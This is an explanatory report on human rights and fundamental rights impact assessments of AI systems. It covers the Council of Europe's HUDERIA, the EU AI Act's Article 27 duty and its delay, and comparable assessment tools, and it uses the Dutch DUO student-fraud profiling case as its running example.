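# Human rights impact assessment of AI systems: how European and other regional tools are designed and used

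## What a human rights impact assessment of AI is

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how a project, product or system could affect people's human rights and what to do about it. For an AI system that sorts, scores or watches people, assessors examine who might be harmed, how badly, and whether the organisation should change the system or drop it. Europe's two main tools are HUDERIA, a voluntary method published by the Council of Europe, and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out before they use certain high-risk systems.

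A Dutch case illustrates the harm at stake. Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, chose students for fraud checks using a simple scoring rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The rule did not use ethnicity, but it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for more than ten years, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). More than 350,000 students received a score. The education minister has since accepted that the state is liable and set aside 80 million euros for compensation and the cost of paying it out, according to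 *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

There is a fair chance that an assessment would have caught this. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) reports that the developers based the design on their "experiences" and "common sense", and that the agency never evaluated the system's human rights impact, although some of its employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias. DUO held no data on migration background, so an assessor could not have found the problem from its files alone. But the national statistics office could calculate the figures for whole groups, and did so when DUO finally asked. An assessor could have made the same request years earlier.

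In another Dutch scandal, the tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 to spot suspect childcare benefit claims, and its inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Anyone reading the input list would have seen the problem at once, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) recounts that the authorities did not assess the human rights risks before they used the model. To find the harm in DUO's rule, an assessor had to compare what happened to different groups of students, because reading the rule would not have revealed it.

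### Rights, democracy and the rule of law

Human rights are claims that every person has, chiefly against the state, such as claims to equal treatment, privacy or a fair hearing. The usual minimum list is the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two later treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. An HRIA starts from the whole list because a system built for one purpose can affect rights that its designers did not consider. DUO, for example, was trying to protect public money when it sent inspectors to students' homes.

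HUDERIA adds democracy and the rule of law to the list. The rule of law covers equality before the law, fairness in applying it, accountability, legal certainty and openness about procedure. In the DUO case, students and their lawyers knew little about the risk profile and so had trouble challenging decisions that followed from it, and the courts that heard their appeals apparently did not look into the profiling until October 2024. This harmed each student and was also a failure of the legal process that is supposed to correct such harms. Democracy concerns people's ability to take part in public life and to choose and remove their governments. A system that ranks political news might change what a whole electorate sees without wronging any single reader badly enough for a complaint.

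For this reason, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) suggests weighing impacts on human rights differently from impacts on democracy and the rule of law. For human rights, assessors may consider grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, they may look for wide and lasting effects on institutions and society.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) calls the inclusion of democracy methodologically problematic, because it is hard to define a benchmark for the level of democracy and to quantify one AI system's effect on it. This is a good reason not to score the effect, but a weaker reason not to ask about it at all. The objection is weakest for the rule of law, where much of what matters can be checked, such as whether a student can find out why an inspector came to the door and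 whether a court can review the reason.

### What states and companies owe

The division of duties comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. Under Principle 1, states *must* protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. Under Principle 11, companies *should* respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with any harm in which they are involved. The verbs differ because states already have obligations under international human rights law, while the Principles create no new obligations under that law and set a standard of expected conduct for companies. This standard applies whatever the company's size and whether or not the local government meets its own duties.

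The duty to protect requires a state to take suitable steps against abuse by private firms. The state is not automatically responsible for every such abuse, but it may breach its obligations if it fails to prevent, investigate, punish or redress it. It also keeps its obligations when it outsources. A public employment agency that buys screening software from a company is still part of a state with human rights obligations to job applicants, and under Principle 5, the state should oversee the supplier. DUO was a public body acting on its own account, so it had to *respect* rights directly as well as protect them from others.

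To meet their responsibility, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing their actual and potential impacts, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked, and telling outsiders about it. The HRIA is the first of these steps. The Principles describe its purpose as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people". Assessors identify who may be affected, list the rights in question and work out how the planned activity could harm those people. They get help from human rights experts and consult the people who may be affected. They do this before a new activity starts, then repeat it before major changes and periodically.

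This differs from ordinary corporate risk management in two ways. It focuses on risks to people and treats risks to the company's profits or reputation as a separate matter. It also judges how serious an impact is by its scale, its scope and how far it can be undone, three measures that HUDERIA later adopted. A company cannot offset a harm by doing good elsewhere, and it may still be liable for harm it causes even if it has done its due diligence.

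### Four kinds of assessment

Organisations that use AI encounter several assessments with similar names. These overlap a good deal and are easiest to tell apart by the question each is meant to answer.

| Assessment | Main question | The same question about DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment (HRIA) | How could this system affect people's rights, and what should we do about it? | Do the checks fall harder on some groups, is there a good enough reason, and can students contest the result? |
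| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What risks does our use of personal data create, and do we need to use the data this way? | Does DUO need to compare students' addresses with their parents' in order to find fraud? |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | How much could this automated system affect the public, and what controls does that call for? | How much weight does the score carry in a decision that can cost a student the grant? |
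| Technical risk assessment | Does the system work reliably, securely and without measurable bias? | How often does the rule flag students who live where they say they do? |

EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment formally covers more than privacy, but because it starts from the data, it can easily miss harms that have little to do with data handling. Algorithmic impact assessments are mostly for public bodies. Canada's federal government has a well-known questionnaire whose answers produce an impact level, which determines the safeguards required. Technical risk assessments draw on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though NIST's framework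 is not purely technical, since it also covers harm to people. The fundamental rights impact assessment in the AI Act is a type of human rights impact assessment that the law requires in particular cases.

The audit by Holstege and colleagues shows the difference between a technical finding and a human rights finding. They ran DUO's data for 2014 through software that groups students by how the rule treated them, without using anyone's background. Of the 214,599 students in the analysis, 35,042 were in a group where the rule had marked half as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two groups. Using totals from the statistics office, the researchers then estimated that 41% of the students in the first group had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

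That is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but the researchers say their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself. European law allows a neutral rule to disadvantage one group more than others if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Someone has to judge whether the rule meets these conditions, and the work of an HRIA begins with that judgement.

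An HRIA also has to examine what staff do with an algorithm's output. Figures in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) show that the rule labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. DUO's staff then reviewed the files by hand and chose whom to visit. At that stage, students with a migration background were 6.2 times as likely as the rest to get a visit. Even among students whom the rule had rated low risk, they were 1.8 times as likely. The statistics office cautioned that this does not prove prejudice among the staff, since an instruction to leave student housing out of the visits could have had the same effect. A test of the scoring rule alone would have missed most of the gap.

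Another question is whether to use such a system at all. A Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism considered this in its interim report "Principles for profiling", dated 7 May 2026. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission found that DUO had not looked hard enough at alternatives to the algorithm. It recommended random checks or checks on everyone. The minister had already ordered DUO to switch to random checks in 2023, as soon as the scandal broke. A DPIA partly addresses whether to use a system, since it covers whether the processing is necessary, but a technical assessment can easily take the system's existence for granted.

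### The Council of Europe and the European Union

In human rights law, "regional" describes arrangements among the states of one part of the world, unlike the United Nations' global arrangements or a single country's national ones. The Americas and Africa have regional human rights systems with their own courts. Two European organisations are relevant here, and people often confuse them.

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states, including all 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Its central treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. People who believe a member state has violated their rights under the convention can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The Council drafts treaties, which bind the states that choose to join them, and issues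 non-binding guidance, but it cannot pass laws. HUDERIA is part of this guidance, while the Council's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024.

An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies and public authorities in the 27 member states, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the last word on what it means. The EU also has its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is why the AI Act uses the term "fundamental rights" where the Council of Europe uses "human rights". The rights themselves largely overlap. In practice, the AI Act can require an organisation to carry out an assessment, while the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method is voluntary. A Dutch agency may fall under the AI Act's duty and can also use HUDERIA if it finds the method helpful. A British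 agency working only at home can use HUDERIA but has no duty under the AI Act.

### How HUDERIA came about

In 2019, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights included human rights impact assessments among ten recommended areas of action on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021). From 2019 to 2021, the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence studied what a legal framework for AI might contain. One of its working groups asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline for an impact assessment into a usable tool.

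The Institute submitted its proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, in September 2021. It covered the whole life of an AI project and included HUDERIA as the impact assessment. The proposal's template listed specific questions for assessors under each principle, such as whether the system could leave people unsure if they were dealing with a machine or a human. It also had a scoring scheme, which later drew criticism.

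The proposal's stated purpose was to help projects comply with a binding legal framework on AI. But the version that the Council of Europe eventually adopted, HUDERIA, is stand-alone guidance without legal effect, and its text rules out using it to help interpret the Framework Convention. States that join the Convention must manage the risks of AI, but they may use HUDERIA for this, adapt it, or choose something else.

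The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had taken over from the ad hoc committee, adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, the general part that describes the process, on 28 November 2024. It adopted the first practical materials at its last plenary meeting, which the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) dates to 3–5 November 2025. These materials contain questions, explanations and examples for context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the first element of the method. The Council of Europe published both parts together in April 2026.

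The Council of Europe's own accounts differ on whether its member states' governments approved these texts or took note of them. On 25 February 2026 the COBRA resources came before the Ministers' Deputies, the diplomats who act for the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body. The formal decision, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2026), is that the Deputies "took note of" the resources. According to a news item of the same day, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Committee of Ministers "has approved" them. The title page of the joint publication also uses "approved" for both the resources and the Methodology, and gives 26 February 2025 as the date for the Methodology. But a summary of that earlier meeting, the Council of Europe's *Deputies meeting 24-26 February 2025* (2025), lists the Methodology among the items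 of which the Deputies "took note", separately from the guidelines and recommendations that they "adopted".

It is safer to rely on the formal wording, that the expert committee adopted HUDERIA and the ministers' representatives took note of it. HUDERIA is not binding either way, so the difference changes no one's duties, but it matters to anyone who wants to cite HUDERIA as the agreed position of 46 governments. The materials were also incomplete in April 2026. Another Council of Europe committee, the CDNET, was to develop and adopt the resources on involving affected people and the guidance on roles and responsibilities during that year.

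## Who must carry out an assessment, and when

HUDERIA does not require anyone to carry out an assessment, so a legal duty has to come from a treaty or a statute. Europe's treaty, the Framework Convention, is not in force as of December 2026. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act contains a duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but it does not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the nearest thing to a general duty in the EU is the requirement to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

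### The Framework Convention

Chapter V of the Convention, which consists of a single article, requires each state to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect the context in which people use a system and the severity and probability of its possible impacts. They must include monitoring and documentation and continue throughout the system's life. The requirements to consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and to test a system before its first use apply only "where appropriate". Each state must also consider whether any use of AI calls for a moratorium or a ban.

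The chapter places the duty on the state, and an agency or company will normally be bound only through national law. The chapter does not prescribe a form of assessment or name the organisation that must do it, so a state could comply through a statute such as the AI Act or through administrative rules for its ministries.

The treaty does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international human rights law. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that tested a recruitment filter on real applicants could easily lose that exemption.

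The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which they have chosen. The Dutch government's treaty register, treatydatabase.overheid.nl, reproduces three such declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act, and added that other EU law may contribute.

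The Convention, as the EU applies it, is therefore unlikely to require an assessment from a private company in the EU where the AI Act does not.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect roughly three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's, so the treaty was not yet in force, although some accounts wrongly say it took effect in 2025. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from member states.

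### Which organisations Article 27 covers

Whether an organisation must carry out a FRIA depends on the system and on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The system must be high-risk because it is used in one of seven areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act: biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 27 excludes the eighth Annex III area, critical infrastructure, and AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

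*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers deployers that are bodies governed by public law or private entities providing public services. It also covers deployers that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

| Deployer and use | FRIA required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public employment agency filtering job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the agency is a public body |
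| Private employer filtering job applicants | No | The use is high-risk, but an ordinary employer is neither a public body nor a provider of public services |
| Bank scoring people who apply for credit | Yes | The duty applies to credit scoring by any deployer |
| Water utility running its supply network | No | Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, even if the utility is public |

An organisation may need an FRIA for one use of AI but not for another. The bank does not need one when it uses AI to filter its own job applicants or to detect financial fraud. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU notes the fraud exclusion in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025). The water utility is exempt only for AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact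 assessment*. If the utility is city-owned and uses AI to screen applicants for engineering jobs, it needs an FRIA, as the employment agency does.

Article 27 does not require private employers to assess how recruitment software affects applicants' fundamental rights, but compliance websites often get this wrong. *FRIA Template for Annex III, 4 (Employment AI)* on compliance-kit-ejs.pages.dev, for example, describes the assessment as mandatory for deployers of high-risk employment AI in general. Recruitment software is high-risk, and employers that use it do have other duties under Article 26. They must monitor how the system works, tell applicants that it is being used to make or help make decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee it. They will usually need a DPIA as well.

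The boundary of "private entities providing public services" is less clear. The Act's *Recital 96*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, links such entities to public-interest tasks in areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private hospital that uses AI to triage patients is probably covered. Article 27 applies according to who the deployer is and does not require the system to form part of the public service. On that wording, the hospital also needs a FRIA if it uses AI to shortlist nurses, while a hotel of the same size that uses the same software to hire receptionists does not.

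This is hard to defend from an applicant's point of view, since a wrongful rejection does much the same harm whoever the employer is. The better defence of the rule is constitutional, because public bodies owe human rights duties directly, while private employers mostly owe them through ordinary legislation such as equality law. That explains why public bodies come first, but not why the rule covers banks and insurers but leaves out large private employers.

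Article 27 also applies only if the tool is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that *infers* how to generate its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The developers of DUO's scoring rule based it on their own judgement, so it might well have fallen outside the definition, and Article 27 would then not have required anyone to assess it. A public body with a simple scoring rule may therefore have good reason to assess it even when the AI Act does not apply.

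### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 requires six elements. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for a public employment agency that buys software to filter applicants.

| Point | What the deployer must set out | At the employment agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose | When the software sorts applications, and what staff do with the result |
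| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Whether it filters every vacancy or only those with many applicants, and for how long |
| (c) | The kinds of people and groups likely to feel the effects | Applicants, including older people and people with gaps in their work history |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | The filter rejects qualified people who spent years caring for children |
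| (e) | How human oversight will work, according to the provider's instructions | Who can overrule the filter, and whether they ever see the applications it rejects |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | How an applicant complains, and who has the authority to switch the filter off |

The list requires less than the HRIA described in the UN Guiding Principles. It gives no method for rating the severity of a harm and does not require the deployer to consider whether the agency needs the system. Point (f) covers what happens after a risk has materialised, so a deployer that reads it literally could describe a complaints desk and leave the filter unchanged. Article 27 also does not forbid deployment when the findings are bad. CECU describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements apart from submitting a completed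 template.

The deployer must do the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on a FRIA it has already done or on an existing assessment by the provider. An agency with twenty branches that all use the filter in the same way would therefore not need twenty assessments. A provider's assessment is a weaker substitute, since the provider is unlikely to know what staff in a particular office do with a rejected application.

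The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. There is no fixed interval, although the compliance template for employment AI says re-evaluation is required every quarter. Relying on the deployer's own judgement gives attentive organisations flexibility, but careless ones may miss changes. For example, an agency that never checks who gets rejected will have little reason to conclude that anything has changed.

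After completing the assessment, the deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems under the Act, and send it the completed template. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system onto the market under an emergency procedure for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to implement the Act, must supply the template. The Commission published the Office's draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which turns the six elements into questions. A draft explanatory notice covers matters such as who must do a FRIA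 and when. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans a version that they can fill in online.

An organisation that starts work now can safely structure its assessment around the six elements, since they are in the Act and the draft follows them. The wording of the draft questions may still change.

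### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Under the original Act, Article 27 would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the Council adopted the following summer. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They postpone the duties of providers and deployers of Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

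The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council rejected this and fixed the date in the law, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems that reach the market before the start date are exempt from the new duties unless their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption depends on when the first unit reached the market. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment filter in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model for years without extra obligations, as long as it does not significantly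 change the design.

The exemption's effect on the FRIA is less clear. It refers to "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so a bank that buys an old credit-scoring model in 2029 could argue that it need not assess the model. The recital concentrates on providers and does not settle the point. Public authorities and the suppliers of systems intended for them must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, gives the same date. A public employment agency that buys an older product may therefore have until then to comply, two years and eight months after the date that most summaries report.

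The third change concerns the DPIA. Under the original text, the FRIA would "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations in Article 27. The new text allows the deployer to cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. The template must allow for this.

This could save the employment agency work. Its DPIA will already describe what data the software takes from applications, why the agency needs it, and some of the risks to applicants. But the permission covers only obligations that the DPIA has met. If the DPIA concentrates on data security and never mentions carers with gaps in their work history, a cross-reference to it does not satisfy point (d).

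Civil society groups had feared a worse outcome. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), reports that some in industry wanted to abolish the FRIA, and that the DPIA might in effect have replaced it. ECNL accepts cross-references between the two and had recommended them in its own guide. EDRi and its co-signatories also accept avoiding duplication, but worry that deployers will simply assert that the DPIA covers everything, even harms unrelated to personal data. Much will depend on whether the final template requires deployers to show which passage of the DPIA answers each question.

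### Whether the delay was justified

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the delay was needed mostly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have made compliance more expensive and might have led countries to apply the rules differently. The legislators say the changes simplify the rules without reducing the level of protection.

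EDRi's paper rejects this because organisations can use AI in areas such as welfare, policing and recruitment without the full safeguards for sixteen more months, and better standards later will not help people harmed in the meantime. The signatories say the EU should have responded to late guidance with more money and support for authorities. They also object that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment of its own. Both the joint paper and ECNL warn that the exemption for existing systems rewards providers for rushing products to market before the deadline.

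The readiness argument is stronger for providers, who have to design and test systems against technical requirements, than it is for the FRIA. An employment agency can work out which applicants its software might wrongly reject without a European standard. It does need a template to submit, and in August 2026 there was not even a public draft. It also needs information from the provider, which it is meant to use under point (d). Had the FRIA started on time while the provider's duties waited, deployers would have had to assess systems before providers owed them that information. This is a fair reason for keeping the two dates together. It does not justify exempting an unchanged product indefinitely just because one copy reached the market in time, and on that point the critics have the better argument.

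### The provider's duty and the way out of it

The provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, has its own assessment duty under Article 9. It must run a risk management process for as long as the high-risk system is in use. In this process, it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

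Article 9 therefore concerns the product in general, and Article 27 concerns one organisation's use of it. The maker of a recruitment filter should discover that the filter marks down career breaks, but cannot know that one agency's staff never open the rejected files, or that another agency's clients are mostly parents returning to work. An organisation that develops a system for its own use, as DUO did with its scoring rule, has both duties if the system is high-risk and the organisation falls under Article 27.

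Article 9 also benefits the private employer in the earlier example, because its filter must be examined for risks to fundamental rights. However, nobody has to examine how that employer uses the filter.

All of this depends on the system being high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work that a person has already completed; do a preparatory task; or look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, is never exempt.

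Software that converts CVs into one format could probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not, because ranking them is profiling. Tools that summarise each CV for a recruiter fall in between. A provider might call that task preparatory, but if the summary leaves out a relevant qualification, the recruiter may reject the applicant without knowing about it.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights is concerned that providers will read the exemption too broadly in cases like this, when even a simple or preparatory tool can affect people's rights. It raised the concern in a report based on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI, which Riehle (2026) summarises in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*. The provider alone decides whether the exemption applies. If it declares that its tool is not high-risk, the deployer, here the employment agency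 that buys the tool, has no duty under Article 27.

Providers can exempt their own systems, which ECNL calls "possibly the biggest loophole in the AI Act". As one check on this, they must register the exempted systems in a public database. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have abolished that registration. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the entry, which no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is available. Providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it. But an authority needs some reason to ask, and the shorter entry gives journalists and researchers less information with which to raise concerns. An agency buying a supposedly exempt tool can protect itself by asking for the provider's reasoning before signing the contract.

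### Whether member states may require more

A member state could try to fill these gaps with its own law, but EU law limits how far it can go. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, so that a supplier faces one set of rules in 27 countries. A member state that added its own design requirements for recruitment software would defeat that purpose and risk a legal challenge.

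One argument in the legal literature is that public authorities do not restrict trade in AI products when they make decisions about their own use of AI. It draws on *Keck and Mithouard* (1993), a case on trade in goods, in which the Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product itself from rules about how shops sell it. The Court held that rules about selling do not hinder trade between member states if they affect domestic and imported goods alike. By analogy, an agency that decides against using AI, or that carries out a deeper assessment than Article 27 requires, is only deciding how to run its own services, and the product can still circulate freely. A supplier that loses a sale as a result would have no claim under internal market law or EU fundamental rights law.

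This argument is persuasive where a ministry or agency decides for itself, or where a government instructs its own agencies. On this view, a government could tell every public body to assess simple scoring rules like DUO's, or to use HUDERIA in full. The analogy is weaker for a law requiring all private employers to carry out a FRIA, because such a law could shrink the market for the software and looks more like the kind of rule the AI Act was meant to harmonise. But Article 2(11) of the Act expressly allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The Act does not specify whether job applicants count as workers. If they do, a member state could require the private employer to carry out the same assessment as the public agency.

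## Choosing an assessment tool

Article 27 lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain but does not explain how an employment agency should work out the answers. Several organisations have published tools to help with this. The tools differ most in how much judgement they leave to the people who fill them in. Some require a team to discuss open questions for several hours and write down its reasoning, while others have an official pick answers from a list, which a formula then converts into an impact level.

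### The European tools

HUDERIA has four elements. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), assessors collect facts about the system and decide how much further assessment it needs. In the stakeholder engagement process, they seek the views of people the system may affect. In the risk and impact assessment, they then examine how each harm could occur and how serious it would be. The mitigation plan sets out what the organisation will do about each harm and who is responsible. Assessors repeat the work in an iterative review when the system or its surroundings change.

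The Council of Europe lets users change the order of these elements or use only some of them. Users also decide whether to rate risks in numbers or words.

ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, jointly produced *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025). It is meant for deployers under the AI Act, especially public authorities, and includes a questionnaire template. ECNL's training module, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, lists the five phases of the process in order: planning and scoping, assessing and mitigating impacts, deciding on deployment and reporting publicly, monitoring and reviewing, and consulting affected groups. Although consultation is listed last, it is supposed to run through the whole process.

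Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, designed a more compact FRIA model. The Catalan data protection authority, which supervises public bodies in Catalonia, published it with worked cases in January 2025. The model has three stages: planning and identifying risks, analysing them, and managing them. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately and do not add the ratings into a total, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk to equal treatment.

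The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) resembles a script for a series of meetings. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021 and revised it in February 2026. The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), has five parts. In the first four, the team discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what the algorithm and its data are, how staff will use the output, and which rights it affects. In the fifth, it weighs the interests on both sides and advises whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions, and a senior official or politician then decides.

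Gerards and colleagues recommend that four to seven people meet in one room with a discussion leader. A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer must take part. They suggest two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with a gap for the lawyer to research the relevant legislation and case law. For a team of six, the meetings alone take thirty hours of staff time.

Unlike Article 27, the Dutch tool also covers algorithms that are not AI. It is suitable for any "impactful" algorithm, including one that influences how the government categorises a person or group. DUO's scoring rule would have qualified. The team would have had to record how the decision rules came about and what assumptions they contained, and "common sense" would have looked like a weak justification in writing.

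### Canada, ISO and UNESCO

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. This questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The level affects what outside review the system needs and how much a human must take part in decisions. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it has built.

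ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Companies can use it alongside ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, which requires such an assessment but gives less detail on how to do it. ISO/IEC 42005 contains recommendations and a sample template, but organisations cannot get certified for following it. It suits companies that already use ISO standards to manage quality or security. A job applicant who wants to know what the standard recommends for employers will normally have to buy a copy.

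UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to help implement its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. The team first describes the project and the people it affects, then answers questions under the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. The assessment is organised around these principles rather than around human rights, although the principles reflect human rights throughout.

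### How the tools compare

The first table shows who does the work and what they have at the end.

| Tool | Who answers | Type of questions | Result | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | A mixed team at the developer or user | Open; the team may add scores | Mitigation plan, with remedies where appropriate | Suggested |
| ECNL and Danish Institute guide | The deployer's team | Scenarios, with severity and likelihood | Decision whether to deploy | Summary |
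| Mantelero's model | A team with expert knowledge of rights | Open questions, then a rating for each right | Risk level for each right, and measures to lower it | Catalan authority published worked cases |
| Dutch FRAIA | Four to seven people, including a lawyer | Open | Written advice on whether to deploy | Encouraged |
| Canada's questionnaire | The federal department | Fixed and scored | Impact level with set requirements | Mandatory |
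| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Guidance with a sample template | Documented assessment | Left to the organisation |
| UNESCO's assessment | The public body's project team | Mostly open | Documented assessment | Encouraged |

Who takes part in an assessment matters at least as much as the questions. A recruitment manager who has already promised new software to head office can easily complete any of these forms. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute, quoted in ECNL's module, looks for a team with human rights knowledge and a mandate that includes advising against deployment. The explanatory document for the Dutch tool, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends including at least two people who understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the team does not depend on one person's account.

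The second table compares what the tools cover.

| Tool | Rights covered | Democracy and the rule of law | Part played by affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | All human rights | Yes, both | A separate element, which users may scale down or skip |
| ECNL and Danish Institute guide | EU Charter rights | Not a separate subject in the five phases | Consultation in every phase |
| Mantelero's model | EU Charter rights | No | Possible, alongside experts |
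| Dutch FRAIA | Personal, freedom, equality and procedural rights | Partly, through a question on effects on society | A question on whether they have a say; they may also join |
| Canada's questionnaire | Rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy and other interests | Not a separate subject | Questions about who was consulted |
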